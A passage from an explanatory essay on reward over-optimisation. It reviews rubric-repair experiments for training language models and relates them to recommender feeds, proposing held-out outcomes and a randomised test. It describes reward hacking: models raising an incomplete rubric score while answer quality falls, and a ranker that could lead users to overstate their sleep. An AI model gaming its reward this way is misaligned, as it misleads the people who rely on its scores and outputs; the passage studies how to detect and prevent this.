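Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in the rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. An independent judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds, after which the rubric stays fixed.

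The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. The repair barely lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria, not more of them. Models trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect because they infer it from results adjusted for length and formatting. They did not report how the reward and a separate measure of quality diverged during training.

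Of the three repairs, this one is closest to fixing the target first, and it is a good use of the time before training. However, the attacking model may miss loopholes that a system could find by searching through millions of outputs.

### From chatbot answers to feeds

Recommenders have some similar faults. A feed's value function is also a weighted sum, so one strength can compensate for a serious weakness. In the earlier example with X's weights, the jibe at a football club ranked first because its predicted replies added 0.300 points, while its 0.3% chance of a "Not interested", at a weight of −43, subtracted only 0.129. Suppose engineers counted replies only when the predicted chance of "Not interested" was below 0.2%. The jibe would fail this test, and its score would drop from 0.196 to −0.104. The holiday photo, whose chance of "Not interested" is 0.1%, would keep its score of 0.107.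 This kind of grouping is easy to build, but the results for medical answers don't show how users would respond to it.

Other differences make the numbers a poor guide to feeds. A judge can check whether an answer mentions a hospital, but it can't tell from a video whether a particular viewer will sleep badly. Criteria for a feed therefore describe the content, while the intended outcome is an effect on the viewer. The experiments also measured quality by language models' judgments or by scores on written criteria, without tracking what happened to people who acted on the advice.

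Another difference is that a language model can compose an answer to fit the rubric, while a recommender must choose from what people have made. That may limit the damage at first. But over time creators learn what the ranking rewards and supply it, as publishers did after Facebook's change. None of the rubric experiments included people who could adapt in this way. The general finding that optimising an incomplete reward can raise the score while quality falls probably applies to recommenders too, but the size of the fall and how much each repair would help may differ.

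### The case against freezing

Chatbot developers usually deal with over-optimisation by revising the target rather than freezing it. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard remedy as periodically collecting fresh human feedback and using it to update the reward model, though they note that this is slow and expensive. Fresh feedback helps because it covers outputs that may have been too rare for anyone to rate before optimisation.

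In Gao and colleagues' simplified calculation, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of retraining rounds, so ten rounds bring half the benefit of a hundred. By this rough estimate, a company that can't afford constant surveys could still gain a good deal from a few well-timed ones.

A fixed measure is also easier for people to game. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses four defences, each of which a video service could use:

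- Secrecy would mean not telling creators exactly which signals raise a video's rank.
- Randomisation would mean varying the signals that count from week to week, much as Rubric Dropout varies criteria.
- Diversification would mean using many signals, so that faking one earns little.
- Post hoc specification would mean choosing the exact measure after creators have already made their videos.

Secrecy conflicts with the demand in *Better Feeds* that platforms publish their ranking weights, and choosing an outcome after the test seems to conflict with registering it in advance. The second conflict is easier to resolve. Registration guards against researchers picking a flattering measure, while late choice guards against people preparing for a known one. A company could register 20 questions with an independent body, along with a rule for drawing five of them by lottery when the test ends. Nobody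 could then choose the questions to suit the results or prepare for those five alone.

Refreshing also carries risks, especially when a company changes the measure as well as the data. Retraining a model on new answers to the same question is less risky than changing the question because the answers were disappointing. If a team checks ten unrelated outcomes of a change that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%. A team that can redefine success each month will therefore often find an apparent success, even when its changes have no effect.

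Fresh feedback can also come from users whom the system has already changed, and retraining may not remove the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues describe. Both problems are reasons to keep something constant, but not to freeze the reward model. The only advantage of an outdated prediction of a good measure over a current one is that its scores are easier to compare over time. Engineers can keep that advantage by storing an old copy of the model for comparison while ranking with the new one.

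### An outcome that nobody trains on

In each rubric experiment that revealed a fall in quality, researchers detected it with a measure that was not part of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that measure was the physician criteria. On coverage alone, the weighted sum looked like an improvement of 5.5 points, so a developer who reported only coverage would have released the worse model.

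A separate outcome remains useful for judging a recommender system because the system isn't rewarded for raising it. Suppose longer sleep usually goes with better wellbeing. If a service rewards its ranking system for users' reported sleep, the system may find videos that lead people to overstate how much they sleep. It has no incentive to do so if the service uses reported sleep only to judge the result. The Oralytics team separated the two roles to a modest degree by training on a penalised reward and judging by total brushing quality, although these measures overlap.

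Registering the outcome in advance also helps prevent the company's own staff from changing the measure of success later. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's registration, for instance, let readers see which outcomes the researchers had later merged or dropped. If Facebook had registered a wellbeing questionnaire and a comparison group before its 2018 change, staff could not have substituted a rise in comments for the registered result. Registration would have shown sooner and more convincingly whether the ranking had failed, but it would not have improved the ranking.

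Fixing the target first protects less against over-optimisation if a company repeatedly uses the outcome to choose between versions. Suppose a service tests 20 feeds that are all equally good for wellbeing, with 1,600 users on each. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each feed's average has a standard error of 0.5. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9 points better than the true average by luck alone. Releasing it does no harm this time, but the company will believe in an improvement that doesn't exist. Over years, such choices also favour whatever raises the score without raising wellbeing. Testing each winner again on new users corrects for luck but not for this second problem, which requires another measure that isn't used to choose between versions.

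A separate outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. A mood questionnaire, for example, will miss users who feel fine but have lost touch with their friends. The results arrive late, so a harmful ranking may run for months before anyone sees them. A separate outcome therefore can't replace good criteria or fresh data in the reward, but it can show when both have failed.

On this evidence, the best arrangement is to keep the intended outcome and its final measure fixed, train on something else, and update the reward model regularly. Staff may revise the criteria when they find a loophole, as long as they record each change and keep the final measure the same. This is more complicated, because a company must explain why it ranks by one measure and judges the results by another.

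### A direct test in a recommender

The rubric experiments all trained language models, and the field tests of re-ranked feeds did not compare fixed targets with changing ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, registered the same outcomes for all its methods, so it can't show whether registering them improved the feeds. A large video service could test this directly by randomly assigning consenting users to three ways of managing the target.

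| Group | Survey question and criteria | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fixed at the start | Trained once |
| Refreshed | Fixed at the start | Retrained every month on new answers |
| Revised | Open to change every month, after staff see the results | Retrained every month to match |

All three groups would start with the same videos, records and survey question. They would also need the same total number of survey answers, or refreshing might appear better only because it used more data. The frozen group's engineers would receive all their answers at the start, while those in the other two groups would receive some at the start and the rest monthly.

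Within each group, the service would vary the strength of optimisation between users. It would fill each place in a user's feed with the highest-scoring of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 randomly drawn videos. Independent researchers would measure wellbeing with the WHO-5 before the test and six months later. They would survey everyone they had assigned, including people who had stopped using the service, and would keep the answers from the company until the end.

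| Result as optimisation gets stronger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing falls in the frozen group only | The harm came from estimation error, and fresh data corrected it |
| Wellbeing falls in the frozen and refreshed groups but not the revised one | The harm came from specification error, and staff repaired the measure |
| Wellbeing falls in all three while each group's own score rises | Neither fresh data nor revision repaired the target |
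| Wellbeing falls in none | Optimisation was too weak to do harm, or the score had no serious loophole |

The test would have to be large because it mainly compares how much wellbeing changes in different groups when optimisation goes from weak to strong. Comparing two changes takes twice as many people per cell as a simple comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 standard deviations, or about one point on the WHO-5, researchers would need roughly 12,500 people to complete the final survey in each of the 12 cells, or 150,000 in all. Adjusting for answers to the first survey would reduce that number.

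A smaller version could compare the three groups under only the strongest optimisation, which would need about 19,000 final answers. An open feed such as MySky, which has 60,000 users, might just provide that many if enough users agreed to take part and stayed to the end. This version would show which way of managing the target left people best off under heavy optimisation, but not whether heavy optimisation had harmed anybody.

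The revised group's results would also depend on the judgement of the staff who made the revisions, so one careless team could make revision look harmful in general. The service should therefore have several teams make revisions, each for its own share of the users, and treat differences between teams as part of the uncertainty.

Even the full design would miss the problem Facebook had in 2018, when publishers changed their posts to suit the ranking. If all the groups draw on the same creators, a creator who learns to exploit one group's score affects the videos available to the others. To measure that effect, the service would have to assign each whole country or language community to one way of managing the target, which would give it far fewer units to compare than it has users.
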